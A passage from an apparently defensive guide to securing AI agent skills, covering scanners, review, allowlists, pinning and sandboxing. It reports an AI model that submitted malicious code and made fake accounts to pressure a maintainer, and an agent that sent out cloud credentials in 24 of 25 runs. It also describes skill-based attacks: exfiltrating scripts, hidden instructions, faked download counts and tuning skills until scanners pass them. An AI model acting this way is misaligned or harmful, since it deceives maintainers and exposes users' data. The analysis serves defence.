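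This record makes signing look less useful than it would be in a marketplace that vetted its publishers. Attackers choose the easiest way in, and in early 2026 anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, so they had no reason to tamper with downloads or steal signing keys. Signing mainly protects against attacks that were unnecessary at the time. If publishers were vetted, an attacker would have more reason to take over one who had already passed, much as TrojanPony's author took over the 20 repositories. Users would then be safer if that publisher's signing key was kept somewhere a stolen GitHub token couldn't reach.

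## Scanning skills before they are installed

A signature check passes whatever the signer chose to put in the folder. A scanner inspects the contents, so it has a chance of catching a malicious publisher too. ClawHub and skills.sh both use scanners on the skills they list, and anyone can run one on a folder before installing it. Scanners use four methods, usually in combination:

- Pattern rules search the files for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it at once.
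- Program analysis works out how data moves through a script, for instance from a password file to a web address.
- A language model reads the instructions and the code and judges whether they fit the skill's stated purpose.
- A trial run loads the skill into an agent in an isolated environment and records what the agent does.

### One skill in SkillSpector

NVIDIA's scanner uses the first three methods. Suppose an attacker adds a line to build_report.py, the script in the invoice-report example, that sends every invoice to an outside server. Going by the documentation of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the scan would go roughly like this:

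1. Pattern rules search every file. One rule looks for code that sends data to an outside address, and it rates such code a medium risk. It would give the same rating to a script that sends an amount to a currency converter.
2. Program analysis traces the data. It finds that the script sends out the contents of a file it has just read, which is a high risk.
3. If the user has switched this stage on, a language model compares the skill's description with its code. The description mentions only a report, so the upload looks out of place. NVIDIA estimates that about 87% of alerts are correct when this stage is on.

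SkillSpector then adds up points: 50 for each critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. If the upload produced only the two findings above, the score would be (10 + 25) × 1.3 = 45.5. A skill needs a score of at least 51 to be rated "do not install", so one that steals every invoice could be rated only "caution". The individual findings are a better guide than the total, and NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* bases its advice to publishers on them.

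SkillSpector never runs the skill it scans. It can't analyse compiled code or text in images, and it may miss warning signs in languages other than English.

In the trial runs in *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) put a skill and a coding agent in an isolated container and send the agent a request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, they record every file the agent and its programs open, every program started and every address contacted. With the altered invoice-report, the record would show a connection to the attacker's server, unless the script waited a day before uploading or uploaded only invoices above a certain sum. An instruction that changes only what the agent writes leaves no trace in this record either, so the researchers had a language model judge the agent's answers.

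Scanners can also find text that a person reading the skill would overlook, such as instructions in hidden comments or invisible characters. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-checking service, uses Gemini 3 Flash to read a skill's SKILL.md and the files it refers to, and summarise what the skill does. The summary is a prediction from the files, because the skill isn't run. In October VirusTotal reported on 35,878 submitted skills, and *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows up that analysis. Submitted skills aren't a random sample of a marketplace, so the total doesn't show how common hidden instructions are. Hiding an instruction also has a drawback for the attacker. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, only 62.5% of those with hidden instructions passed the trial run, compared with 89.7% of those written entirely around the attack.

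### Detection and false-alarm rates

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills. Guo and colleagues recovered 703 of them from public marketplaces, took 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and had a language model write the other 3,214, keeping only those that passed the trial run. For comparison they used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they assumed to be harmless. These are the results for some of the scanners they tested:

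| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners with language models caught far more attacks, but they also flagged many ordinary skills that install helper programs or ask for access tokens. The other scanners reacted only to explicit evidence, which many attacks don't leave. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate looks better than it should because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

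Harmful prose was harder to catch than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in the instructions, and only 35.8% of those that slanted the agent's output. An example of the last kind would be an instruction to leave one customer's overdue invoices out of a report. Sentry's scanner caught over 91% of the attacks for every kind of harm, which shows that a scanner can catch harmful prose.

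The ranking changes among the 703 skills from real attackers. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of these, because most delivered conventional malware, which it recognises well. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials. The overall figure therefore mainly reflects how well VirusTotal detects conventional malware, and is a poor guide to how well it detects other kinds of malicious skills.

Several research groups have tried to do better than these products. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that works without a language model. They ran it on 266 malicious skills, mostly made by inserting attacks into real ones, and 2,000 harmless skills. It caught 62% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. It found 93% of the attacks that sent data out, 42% of the prompt injections, and none of the 11 that destroyed files on the user's computer.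 The samples for each type are small, but the scanner missed the destructive attacks for a ​clear reason, since a script deletes a user's project with the same command it would use to clear temporary files.

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks spread over several files. In the paper's example, the instructions call for a "diagnostic bundle", a settings file adds the user's cloud password to it, and a script uploads the bundle. The paper's program connects these steps by following the password from one file to the next. It caught 92 of 100 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones.

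Zhao and colleagues go further and translate a skill's instructions into short program-like statements. For example, "Read the key file and upload it" becomes one statement that reads the file and another that sends the result. Ordinary program analysis can then trace data from SKILL.md into a script and back. A language model translates the instructions, but fixed rules determine whether the skill is flagged. On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the method caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, averaged over five models, and 80.2% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 24% of the harmless skills.

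*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses small language models. A company can run these on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send private skills to an outside service. Small models struggle with large folders, so conventional programs first extract the suspicious passages and the model judges only those. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are correct. A perfect scanner would score 1. This one scored 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on another test set, but 0.807 on malicious skills from real marketplaces.

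### How much the test changes the result

Cisco's scanner appears in several studies, and its results vary widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Test | Setting | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Rules only | 91% | 55% |
| *MALSKILLS* | With GPT-5.3-Codex | 96% | 23% |
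| Guo and colleagues | With GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With Qwen3 8B, a small model | 85% | 67% |

The results of the two tests that used only rules differ so much that they look like tests of different products. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a skill as malicious if it triggered even one alert of any kind, which probably explains much of the gap. A published detection rate therefore means little without an explanation of how alerts were turned into verdicts.

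The choice of language model can matter just as much. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) ran AI-Infra-Guard with three models. On one test set, the scanner caught 72.6% of the malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4, although the differences on the other sets were much smaller. The study also found no malicious payload in six skills that test sets had labelled malicious, so some apparent misses were correct.

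Scanners also disagree in daily use. *After the Party* (2026) compared the three that ClawHub uses and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had covered. Even among skills that none of them flagged, the study's reference review would have flagged an estimated 24%. "Flagged" here includes skills that are merely suspicious, so that 24% were not necessarily all malicious.

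### How many alerts are right

In most of these test sets, about half the skills are malicious. In a marketplace the share is usually far smaller, and that changes what an alert means. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
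| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The scanner raises 585 alerts, of which 90 are right, and misses 10 malicious skills. Only about 15% of its alerts are right, because there are so many more harmless skills for it to be wrong about. In general:

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{rq}{rq + f(1-q)}$$

Here $q$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $r$ is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless skills that it flags. If Sentry's scanner had the same $r$ and $f$ in this marketplace as it had on MalSkillBench, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

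The 1% figure is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 from ClawHub, or just under 1%. When a larger share of a marketplace's skills is malicious, an alert is more likely to be right, but a clean result is more likely to be wrong. If 12% of skills were malicious, as Koi's audit suggested for ClawHub in early February, 71% of the example scanner's alerts would be right, but 1.4% of the skills it passed would be malicious. A user who installed only those skills would run a greater risk than someone who picked skills at random, without a scanner, from a marketplace where 1% were malicious.

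Wang, Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven sites. It flagged 620, and their manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. So 65% of its alerts were right, compared with 95% on their balanced test. The formula predicts a much lower share, because flagging 5% of harmless skills, as MalSkills did in the test, would have produced about 7,500 false alarms instead of 220. The harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may do more suspicious-looking things than the average skill. Such tests may therefore overstate the false-alarm rate across a whole marketplace.

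Alfred and Bob (2026), as users of SkillSpector, report less encouraging results in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*. They ran it, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 of its high or critical alerts and found nothing malicious. Seven alerts were accurate, pointing to broad permissions or to old skills that read a password file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, including some about skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it.

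They then planted ten malicious skills of their own. A rule that blocked anything with a high or critical alert stopped nine, but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default rule, which uses the total score, would have let four of the ten through. Ten home-made skills are too few to establish a detection rate, but the test shows how much the choice of rule matters.

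Whether so many false alarms are tolerable depends on who has to deal with them. Checking the 585 alerts in the example at ten minutes each would take almost 100 hours, which a marketplace could manage more easily than a single user. But a user who only wants a skill for making invoice reports can often skip a flagged one and choose another. The false alarm then mostly hurts the honest publisher, who loses a user.

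### Why malicious skills still get through

In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past every scanner it tried, according to its paper *The sorry state of skill distribution*. Real attackers have done this too. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, even though VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, were screening published skills. TrojanPony's fake copy of ponytail, described in the previous section, passed three scans on skills.sh.

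One reason is that attackers can run an open-source scanner on their own computers as often as they like and publish a skill only when it raises no alert. The test sets don't measure this, because nobody kept rewriting their malicious skills until a particular scanner passed them. A marketplace can make this harder by keeping some of its checks private and limiting how often an account may resubmit a skill, but it can't stop attackers from practising on the public tools.

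Whether a skill is harmful also depends on context that a scanner can't learn from the skill's files. *SkillScreen* (2026), which describes another scanner, gives the example of a helper for finding new skills that sends the name of the user's computer to an outside address. The test set labels the helper harmless, but SkillScreen and GPT-5.5 both flagged it. Either answer could be right, depending on who runs the address and whether the user agreed.

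Finally, a scan covers only the version that was scanned. ESET, an antivirus company, had scanned over 60,000 skills, and 28% of them were updates to existing skills. ESET describes a skill that reads the user's API key to rate the quality of videos. That access is legitimate, but a later version could send the key to the author. Zenity's cloned skills, which TechRadar reported on in August, changed in this way. Rescanning every update catches some of these changes, and pinning keeps an unscanned version from replacing a scanned one. Neither helps when the harmful text is on a linked page, as in AIR's experiment.

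### The case for scanning anyway

Scanners are more useful against mass campaigns than Trail of Bits implies when it expects better ones to "help at the margins". Its view may be right for a patient attacker with a particular victim in mind, but most attackers so far have not been patient. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86% relied on a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%. Wang, Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious samples from ClawHub's history and found only 100 different skills among them. Once a marketplace has identified one copy, it can block every identical copy by its digest, with practically no false alarms. Even VirusTotal, which did badly on the full benchmark, caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware.

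An attacker can respond by disguising each copy, but that takes more work than uploading the same folder hundreds of times. A second scanner adds to that work, since scanners make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 missed 419 malicious skills in the *SkillScreen* study, and all five trained versions of SkillScreen caught 346 of them. Anyone who acts on alerts from either scanner also has to deal with the false alarms from both.

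Scanning is also fast. Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector without its language model in about 3.5 seconds per skill, and SkillLite takes 19 to 29 seconds. In the example with 10,000 skills, a clean result cuts the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. The reduction is much smaller if the skill's author kept revising it until the same scanner passed it, and the user can't tell from the result whether that happened.

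## Relying on other people's judgement: community review, curated catalogues and allowlists

A user who can't examine a skill can rely on other people who have used it or read it. OpenClaw advises ClawHub users to look at a skill's stars, downloads, comments and reports before installing it, as well as its owner and scan results. A company can go further and let its staff install only skills that somebody has approved. How much either approach helps depends on who those people are and what they looked at.

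### Stars and download counts

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless backdoor on ClawHub and used a simple loop to repeatedly request the download. He told The Stack that the site neither limited requests nor checked whether they came from the same person. The download count passed 4,000, the skill rose to the top of the chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

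By March, ClawHub limited how often anyone could send requests, and it counted each user or internet address only once an hour for any one skill. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company's researchers got round both rules:

1. They published a skill that connected an agent to Outlook. One function in it, named send_telemetry, sent them the user's name and the computer's domain name.
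2. In ClawHub's public source code, they found a function that adds one to a skill's download count. The developers had left it open to anyone on the internet, and it skipped all the checks.
3. They requested more than 20,000 downloads through it. Within minutes, the skill was first in its category.
4. Over six days, agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

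One user can run a skill many times, so fewer than 3,900 people may have installed it. Silverfort also didn't compare it with an identical skill whose count hadn't been inflated, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those people installed it because of the ranking.

The researchers then asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose theirs, explaining that the skill had the highest score. The score depends partly on downloads, so leaving the choice to an agent didn't stop the trick from working.

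ClawHub fixed the fault within a day of Silverfort's report. Even with the hourly rule working, someone with 100 internet addresses could still add 2,400 downloads a day and reach 20,000 in just over eight days. Attackers can also use someone else's reputation, as AIR did in its June experiment with a skill for a Google product.

Even when a download count is accurate, thousands of downloads may involve no inspection, because most people who download a skill probably don't read it first. The dropper that JFrog investigated on ClawHub passed 5,000 downloads in under three weeks, according to Cohen. The count is more useful to a marketplace deciding which skills to review first.

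### User reports and account age

OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026) describes the marketplace's rules as of February. Any signed-in user could report a skill but had to give a reason, and each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time. If more than three different users reported a skill, the site hid it automatically. A moderator could then restore it, delete it or ban its publisher.

Someone with four accounts could therefore hide 20 skills at once, perhaps including a rival's skill or a security tool. Moderators could undo this and ban the accounts, but only after they noticed. Users also have to notice harm before they can report it. For example, postmark-mcp secretly copied each email to a stranger, and its users would have seen nothing unusual.

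Requiring publishers to have a week-old GitHub account slows an attacker who has just lost an account, but one who plans ahead can register a dozen and let them age. ClawHub may have lengthened the wait to 14 days, the figure in an error message quoted in a user-written guide on the site, but that doesn't change the problem much.

The newer rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* don't specify an account age or a number of reports. ClawHub now checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. A publisher who crosses the threshold for a possible ban can get an automatic warning, then an automatic penalty if a later check finds no improvement. The site may also hide a publisher's new releases until someone reviews the problem. These measures are based on a publisher's whole record, so they should work better against bulk uploads than waiting for users to complain about each skill.

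Any system that counts accounts is open to a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Reviewers therefore have reason to discount requests from many unknown accounts to approve the same skill.

### Chains of vouching and groups of reviewers

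The chains of vouching that eudaemon_0 proposed on Moltbook would replace anonymous counts with named people. Suppose the example skill, invoice-report, comes with four statements. The author wrote it, an auditor found it safe, a third person vouches for the auditor's competence, and the marketplace confirms that these are the files the auditor read. If the user needs all four to be right, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is:

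$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

A chain of ten such links would be right about 60% of the time if their errors were independent. Independence matters less than one might expect. A four-link chain would be right 80% of the time if the errors never coincided and 95% if they always did. A longer list of names can look more reassuring even though it requires more claims to be true.

The arithmetic is different when several people review the same skill and the user rejects it if any of them finds a problem. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of bad skills. If their errors are independent, the share that all three miss is:

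$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

That is 2.7%, a great improvement on any one reviewer. But suppose 20% of bad skills use a trick that none of the three knows, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Together they now miss:

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.20$$

The same three reviewers, with the same individual error rates, could let through 2.7% of bad skills or 20%, depending on how often they miss the same ones. They are likely to miss the same skills if they all use the same scanner, or if they are agents running on the same model. Reviewers who see the first verdict before giving their own may just agree with it, and one person may own all three accounts. A user gains more from reviewers who work differently, such as one who reads the files and another who runs the skill and records what it does.

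When one objection is enough to reject a skill, adding reviewers also means rejecting more good skills. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good skills, and their mistakes are independent, together they will reject about 14%.

The content of an attestation matters as much as the number of people who make it. "I trust this author" gives users no information about the current version of the skill. A useful attestation would include the digest of the files, the date, what the reviewer examined, and the model they used for any test. Users could then trust a reviewer less after a false statement, as CoSAI advises. That penalty works only if a discredited reviewer can't start again with full standing under a new name, so even good new reviewers have to begin with little influence.

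### The case for curated catalogues

The maintainers of a curated catalogue examine each skill before admitting it. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations curate one for their own staff and agents, and strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar sites for agents in sensitive settings. It advises organisations to know where skills come from, pin them to specific versions, and control who can add or update them. Trail of Bits maintains its own open-source collection, so it isn't neutral, but its argument doesn't depend on using that collection.

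One argument for human review is that attackers can't easily test a malicious skill on a reviewer beforehand, as they can on a scanner. The reviewer sees a submission once and can ask who wrote it and why the company needs it.

A company's own reviewers also know things that no scanner can learn from the files. One of Trail of Bits' test skills configured npm to fetch packages from an attacker's server, which the skill described as the company's internal mirror. Cisco's scanner and the scanners on skills.sh rated the skill safe. Someone in the company's IT department could have checked whether it had a mirror at that address.

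Local knowledge also helps reviewers recognise false alarms. Anthropic's own skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that makes LibreOffice load an extra library, sometimes one the script has just compiled. Trail of Bits finds it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious. But the script probably exists because LibreOffice wouldn't otherwise run in Anthropic's sandbox, and a reviewer who knows this can reasonably accept it.

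Reviewers should still read the skill's script closely. If a library with the right name is already in the temporary folder, the script loads it without checking it, so an attacker who can put a file there can run their own code. A reviewer who approved the skill because of Anthropic's name would miss this.

### How companies restrict installation

The main agent products give administrators some control over which skills employees can install. Several distribute skills inside plugins, bundles that can also contain connections to outside services.

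| Product | What an administrator can restrict | Who judges each skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web and desktop apps | Skills that employees create or upload, and what they publish to the company's library | An owner or library manager, if the company requires review |
| Claude Code | Which marketplaces plugins may come from | Whoever runs a permitted marketplace |
| GitHub Copilot CLI and VS Code | Which marketplaces plugins may come from | Whoever runs a permitted marketplace |
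| ChatGPT and Codex plugins | Who may use, upload or publish plugins, and which ones are available | The workspace's administrators |

Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes the most detailed review process of these. When an employee submits a skill, the reviewer sees every file, the result of any scan, and, for an update, what has changed since the published version. The author can keep editing their own copy, but colleagues don't get the edits until the author submits them and somebody approves them. Everyone who uses the skill then gets the new version automatically.

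Many companies won't have this review unless they choose to require it. On Team plans, employees can normally publish to the company's library without approval. On Enterprise plans with scanning switched on, a skill only has to pass the scan by default. Employees on most plans can also share a skill directly with a colleague without approval, and once the colleague enables it, they get later versions automatically. An administrator who wants a person to check every skill has to block direct sharing too.

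Reviewers' own submissions skip the review, which conflicts with the advice in Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* that authors should not review their own skills. A company can follow this advice by having a second person check an owner's skill before the owner uploads it, but the product doesn't enforce this.

In Claude Code, the main control is a setting called strictKnownMarketplaces. According to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, leaving it unset allows every marketplace, and an empty list allows none. Claude Code applies the list to updates as well as new installations, so a developer can't keep fetching plugins from an unlisted marketplace they added before the rule existed. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot CLI and VS Code.

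These lists control where plugins come from, so they don't by themselves stop a developer from copying a skill's folder into a project by hand. The list also has to reach the place where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that a session on Anthropic's servers doesn't read a policy file on the developer's laptop. If a company sends out policies by two routes, Claude Code by default takes most settings from the higher-ranked one and ignores the other without a warning. An allowlist in a file could therefore stop working if another team sets an unrelated option centrally. Administrators can run /status to see which source is in force.

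According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, members of an Enterprise workspace can use plugins by default but can't upload them. Administrators can disable a plugin, offer it, or install it for everyone, and on some plans they can vary this by role.

Administrators can also import a whole marketplace from GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Importing and syncing plugin marketplaces from GitHub*, a daily sync then brings in changes from the repository. If the repository belongs to a stranger, a harmful change could arrive within about a day. A company can avoid this by importing from its own repository, where a colleague has to approve each change before it syncs.

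The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes an allowlist for MCP servers in Codex but doesn't mention one for skills. An entry matches a server's name and its command or web address, so the server's code can change while the entry still matches. If Codex can't fetch a company's central policy and has no valid saved copy, it runs without that policy. A policy installed on the computer doesn't depend on that download.

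### Pinning

Pinning fixes an installed skill to one exact version. If a company pins invoice-report to the digest of version 1.4, its agents keep using those files until somebody changes the pin. That blocks a harmful update, whether the publisher has turned dishonest or a thief has taken over the account. A user who had pinned any of the first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp would not have received the sixteenth. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version is malicious, or if the harmful text is on a page that the skill links to.

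Some settings described as pinning are looser than this. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* describes an option to pin a marketplace to a named point in its repository, and one example uses the name "main". That is usually the branch where developers add new work, so the name refers to different files after each addition. A tag such as v1.4 normally keeps referring to the same files, but the repository's owner can move it to others. A full commit hash can't be moved this way because Git computes it from the content and history.

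Atlan's *Managed installation*, a guide to installing the company's plugin for Claude Code, tells administrators to enter their organisation's approved tag in both the allowlist and the separate setting that adds the marketplace. Atlan warns that entering it in only one of them is a misconfiguration, not a partial pin.

Companies that build their own agents on Claude's API also have to pin skill versions. If a request doesn't name a version, the API uses the latest one, so anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version immediately changes what the company's live agents run. Anthropic recommends pinning live agents to specific versions and keeping the previous version ready in case a new one fails.

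Pinning also blocks good updates. A bug in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had the same effect. A reply in *Plugin marketplace sync is stale*, a thread on the company's forum, confirms that certain marketplaces stayed at the version that was current when the user added them. Pressing "Update" reinstalled the same old copy. If that copy had contained a security flaw, users could have believed they had installed the fix when they hadn't. People who pin on purpose at least know that they have to handle updates themselves.

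### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a compromise between pinning and automatic updates. The company accepts new versions only after they have been public for, say, seven days, in the hope that somebody else will discover a malicious release in that time.

How long to wait depends on how quickly people find attacks. JFrog's researchers described the ClawHub dropper 19 days after it appeared, so a one-week wait would probably not have stopped it, but a one-month wait might have. AIR disclosed the TrojanPony campaign in late November, but its author had been publishing since July, so a one-month wait would not have protected someone who found one of the early copies in September.

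Waiting also delays fixes. Suppose that, of 1,000 updates a company receives over several years, one is malicious and 20 fix serious flaws. There is a 60% chance that somebody exposes the malicious update within a week, and each day that a serious flaw stays unfixed, there is a 0.2% chance that an attacker exploits it. On average, a one-week wait prevents 0.6 attacks and allows 20 × 7 × 0.002 = 0.28. If the daily chance were 1%, it would allow 1.4 attacks and do more harm than good. These numbers are made up, but they show why one waiting period doesn't suit every skill. A skill that handles documents from strangers gives attackers more chances to exploit a known flaw than one that only formats the user's own notes.

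A sensible exception is to let an urgent security fix through early, but only after somebody has read it, because otherwise attackers would call their own updates urgent fixes.

Waiting a week to install a new version can still be useful if everyone does it, because researchers and scanners can examine the release before ordinary users install it. ClawHub applies this idea to plugins. OpenClaw tells publishers to expect that the public won't be able to install new releases until automated security checks finish. This catches only what those checks can detect, but no user has to install an unchecked release first.

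### What an allowlist should contain

An allowlist of publishers also mistakenly treats who published a skill as evidence of what the skill will do. An approved publisher can turn dishonest, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, or release an attacker's code without knowing it, as SolarWinds did.

Badges for verified publishers invite the same mistake, although the companies that award them are fairly clear about what they mean. According to GitHub's *About marketplace badges*, a publisher earns one by proving that it owns its web domain, confirming an email address and requiring two-factor authentication. GitHub warns that it doesn't inspect third-party code. Docker, which runs a registry for packaged software, reviews the publisher by hand and describes its badge as an answer to "who published this". OpenAI's "Verified" badge for plugins covers more. OpenAI reviews the plugin for quality,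 reliability and usefulness, but says this doesn't replace a company's own security review.

A list of reviewed versions avoids this problem. Each entry contains the digest of files that somebody has examined, so a new release isn't approved until somebody examines it too. The reviewer may still miss something, and the skill may behave differently with another model, but the approval is at least based on the skill's contents.

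Claude Code and Copilot offer allowlists of marketplaces, which can be better or worse than allowlists of publishers. If the only permitted marketplace is the company's own repository of reviewed and pinned skills, the allowlist enforces the company's review. If the list includes a large public marketplace, it permits anything that marketplace admits, including skills from publishers the company has never heard of.

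### Newcomers and the cost of review

Short lists favour skills that are already popular. A better invoice skill by an unknown author may never be added, and employees who find the list too restrictive may start copying skill folders by hand.

A fairly short list can cover much of the demand for skills. According to Vercel's figures, the top 375 skills on skills.sh account for 62% of installs. Reviewing them at two hours each would take 750 hours, or roughly five months for one full-time reviewer. The other 38% of installs are spread over about a million skills, which is too many to review in advance. A company can review one of these when an employee asks for it, and judge the files regardless of how well known the author is. Many of these reviews should be short, since most skills contain no scripts. Some good newcomers will still be overlooked, because employees won't request skills they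 haven't heard of.

Over time, reviewing updates takes more work than the first review. Anthropic advises companies to treat every update as a new deployment that needs a full security review. A company with 40 skills that each change once a month would need 480 reviews a year, or 240 hours at half an hour each. Pinning lets the company skip updates it doesn't need. The company can also look more closely at skills that contain scripts, web addresses or instructions to hide actions from the user, all of which Anthropic rates as high risks. Several companies can share the work by using one curated collection, but a reviewer's mistake could then affect all of them, and anyone who gains control of the collection could attack all of them.

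Reading only what has changed saves the most time, but an attacker can exploit this by splitting an attack over several updates. One update to invoice-report might save a copy of each invoice in a folder named "archive", which looks like a sensible backup. Three months later, another might upload everything in "archive" to a server for storing report templates. A reviewer who sees only the second change may not know that the folder contains invoices. Rereading the whole skill whenever an update adds network access or a new script would catch this, and takes much less time than rereading it after every update.

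## Limiting what a skill can do: sandboxes, permissions and human approval

Reviews and scans are meant to detect harmful skills. Even without knowing whether a skill is harmful, a user can ask what the worst possible skill could do with this agent on this computer. If the agent can read a folder of invoices but can't send anything out, no skill can make it leak them, even a malicious one that passed every review.

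In the earlier formula for an agent's behaviour, $b \sim F(s, m, c, p, w)$, the publisher chooses the skill's files $s$, and outsiders can influence the pages and documents in $w$. The user or the user's employer sets the permissions $p$. Let $R(p)$ be the set of everything those permissions make possible. As long as the enforcement works:

$$b \in R(p) \quad \text{for all } s, m, c, w$$

The user therefore doesn't need to predict $F$ and can concentrate on making $R(p)$ acceptably small. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses the term "blast radius" for the damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the potential damage has grown because people give agents more access.

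### What has to enforce a limit

A rule against uploads in the system prompt doesn't shrink $R(p)$, because the model may not follow it. In *Skill-Inject*, agents carried out forbidden actions about a quarter of the time. Anthropic had a worse result in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the prompt came from the user, it didn't look like an attack, and an installed skill is similarly hard to recognize as one.

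When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether that program has access and refuses if it doesn't, regardless of what persuaded the model to try. A proxy can do the same job for network traffic. It is a program outside the sandbox that all traffic has to pass through, and it checks each destination against a list. These limits also apply to any program that the agent's commands start, so a bundled script gets no more access than the command that ran it.

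Some skills run commands before the model can refuse. According to Claude Code's documentation on Agent Skills, a SKILL.md file can contain shell commands that Claude Code runs before the model sees them, so the model receives only their output. Administrators can turn this off for skills that users install.

### Five limits for invoice-report

Suppose the company adds a last step to invoice-report, in which the agent emails the finished report to the finance manager. The skill now has to read confidential files and send something out, and a thief would need the same two abilities. These settings are strict but still let it do its job:

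| Limit | Setting | Enforcer | Harm removed | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the invoices, write only to an output folder | Operating system | Deleting invoices, reading saved passwords | A false report |
| Network | The style guide's address and the company's mail gateway | Proxy outside the sandbox | Uploads to other servers, malware downloads | Data sent through the two permitted addresses |
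| Credentials | The mail password stays outside the sandbox | Mail gateway | Theft of the password | Misuse of the mail account while the skill runs |
| Other programs | Only build_report.py and what it needs | Operating system | Running other software on the computer | Harmful code inside build_report.py |
| Sending and spending | One email, to the finance manager, and no payments | Mail gateway and payment provider | Emails to strangers, purchases | The wrong contents in an email to the right person |

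File permissions can allow or block reading, changing and deleting separately. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025 security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware, which encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Such a skill couldn't encrypt files in a folder shared as read-only.

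An agent needs both file and network limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any private key it can read, and that an agent that can change any file could undermine the network limit. Even a permitted page request can carry data, because the agent could put a customer's name in the web address, and whoever runs the style guide's site would receive it. It would be safer for the company to fetch the guide itself and give the agent a copy.

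The best protection for credentials is to keep them where the skill can't read them. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, programs inside the sandbox get only a limited credential for the user's code repository. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for instance to make sure the agent is sending code only to the branch the user chose, and then attaches the real token. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work.

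Rules about which programs may run are easy to make too broad. OpenAI lets Codex users allow or forbid commands by how they begin. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" would let the agent run build_report.py, but also any Python program it has just written. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, often one that covered every Python or Node program. A rule that names the exact script is better, and pinning the skill keeps the script from changing.

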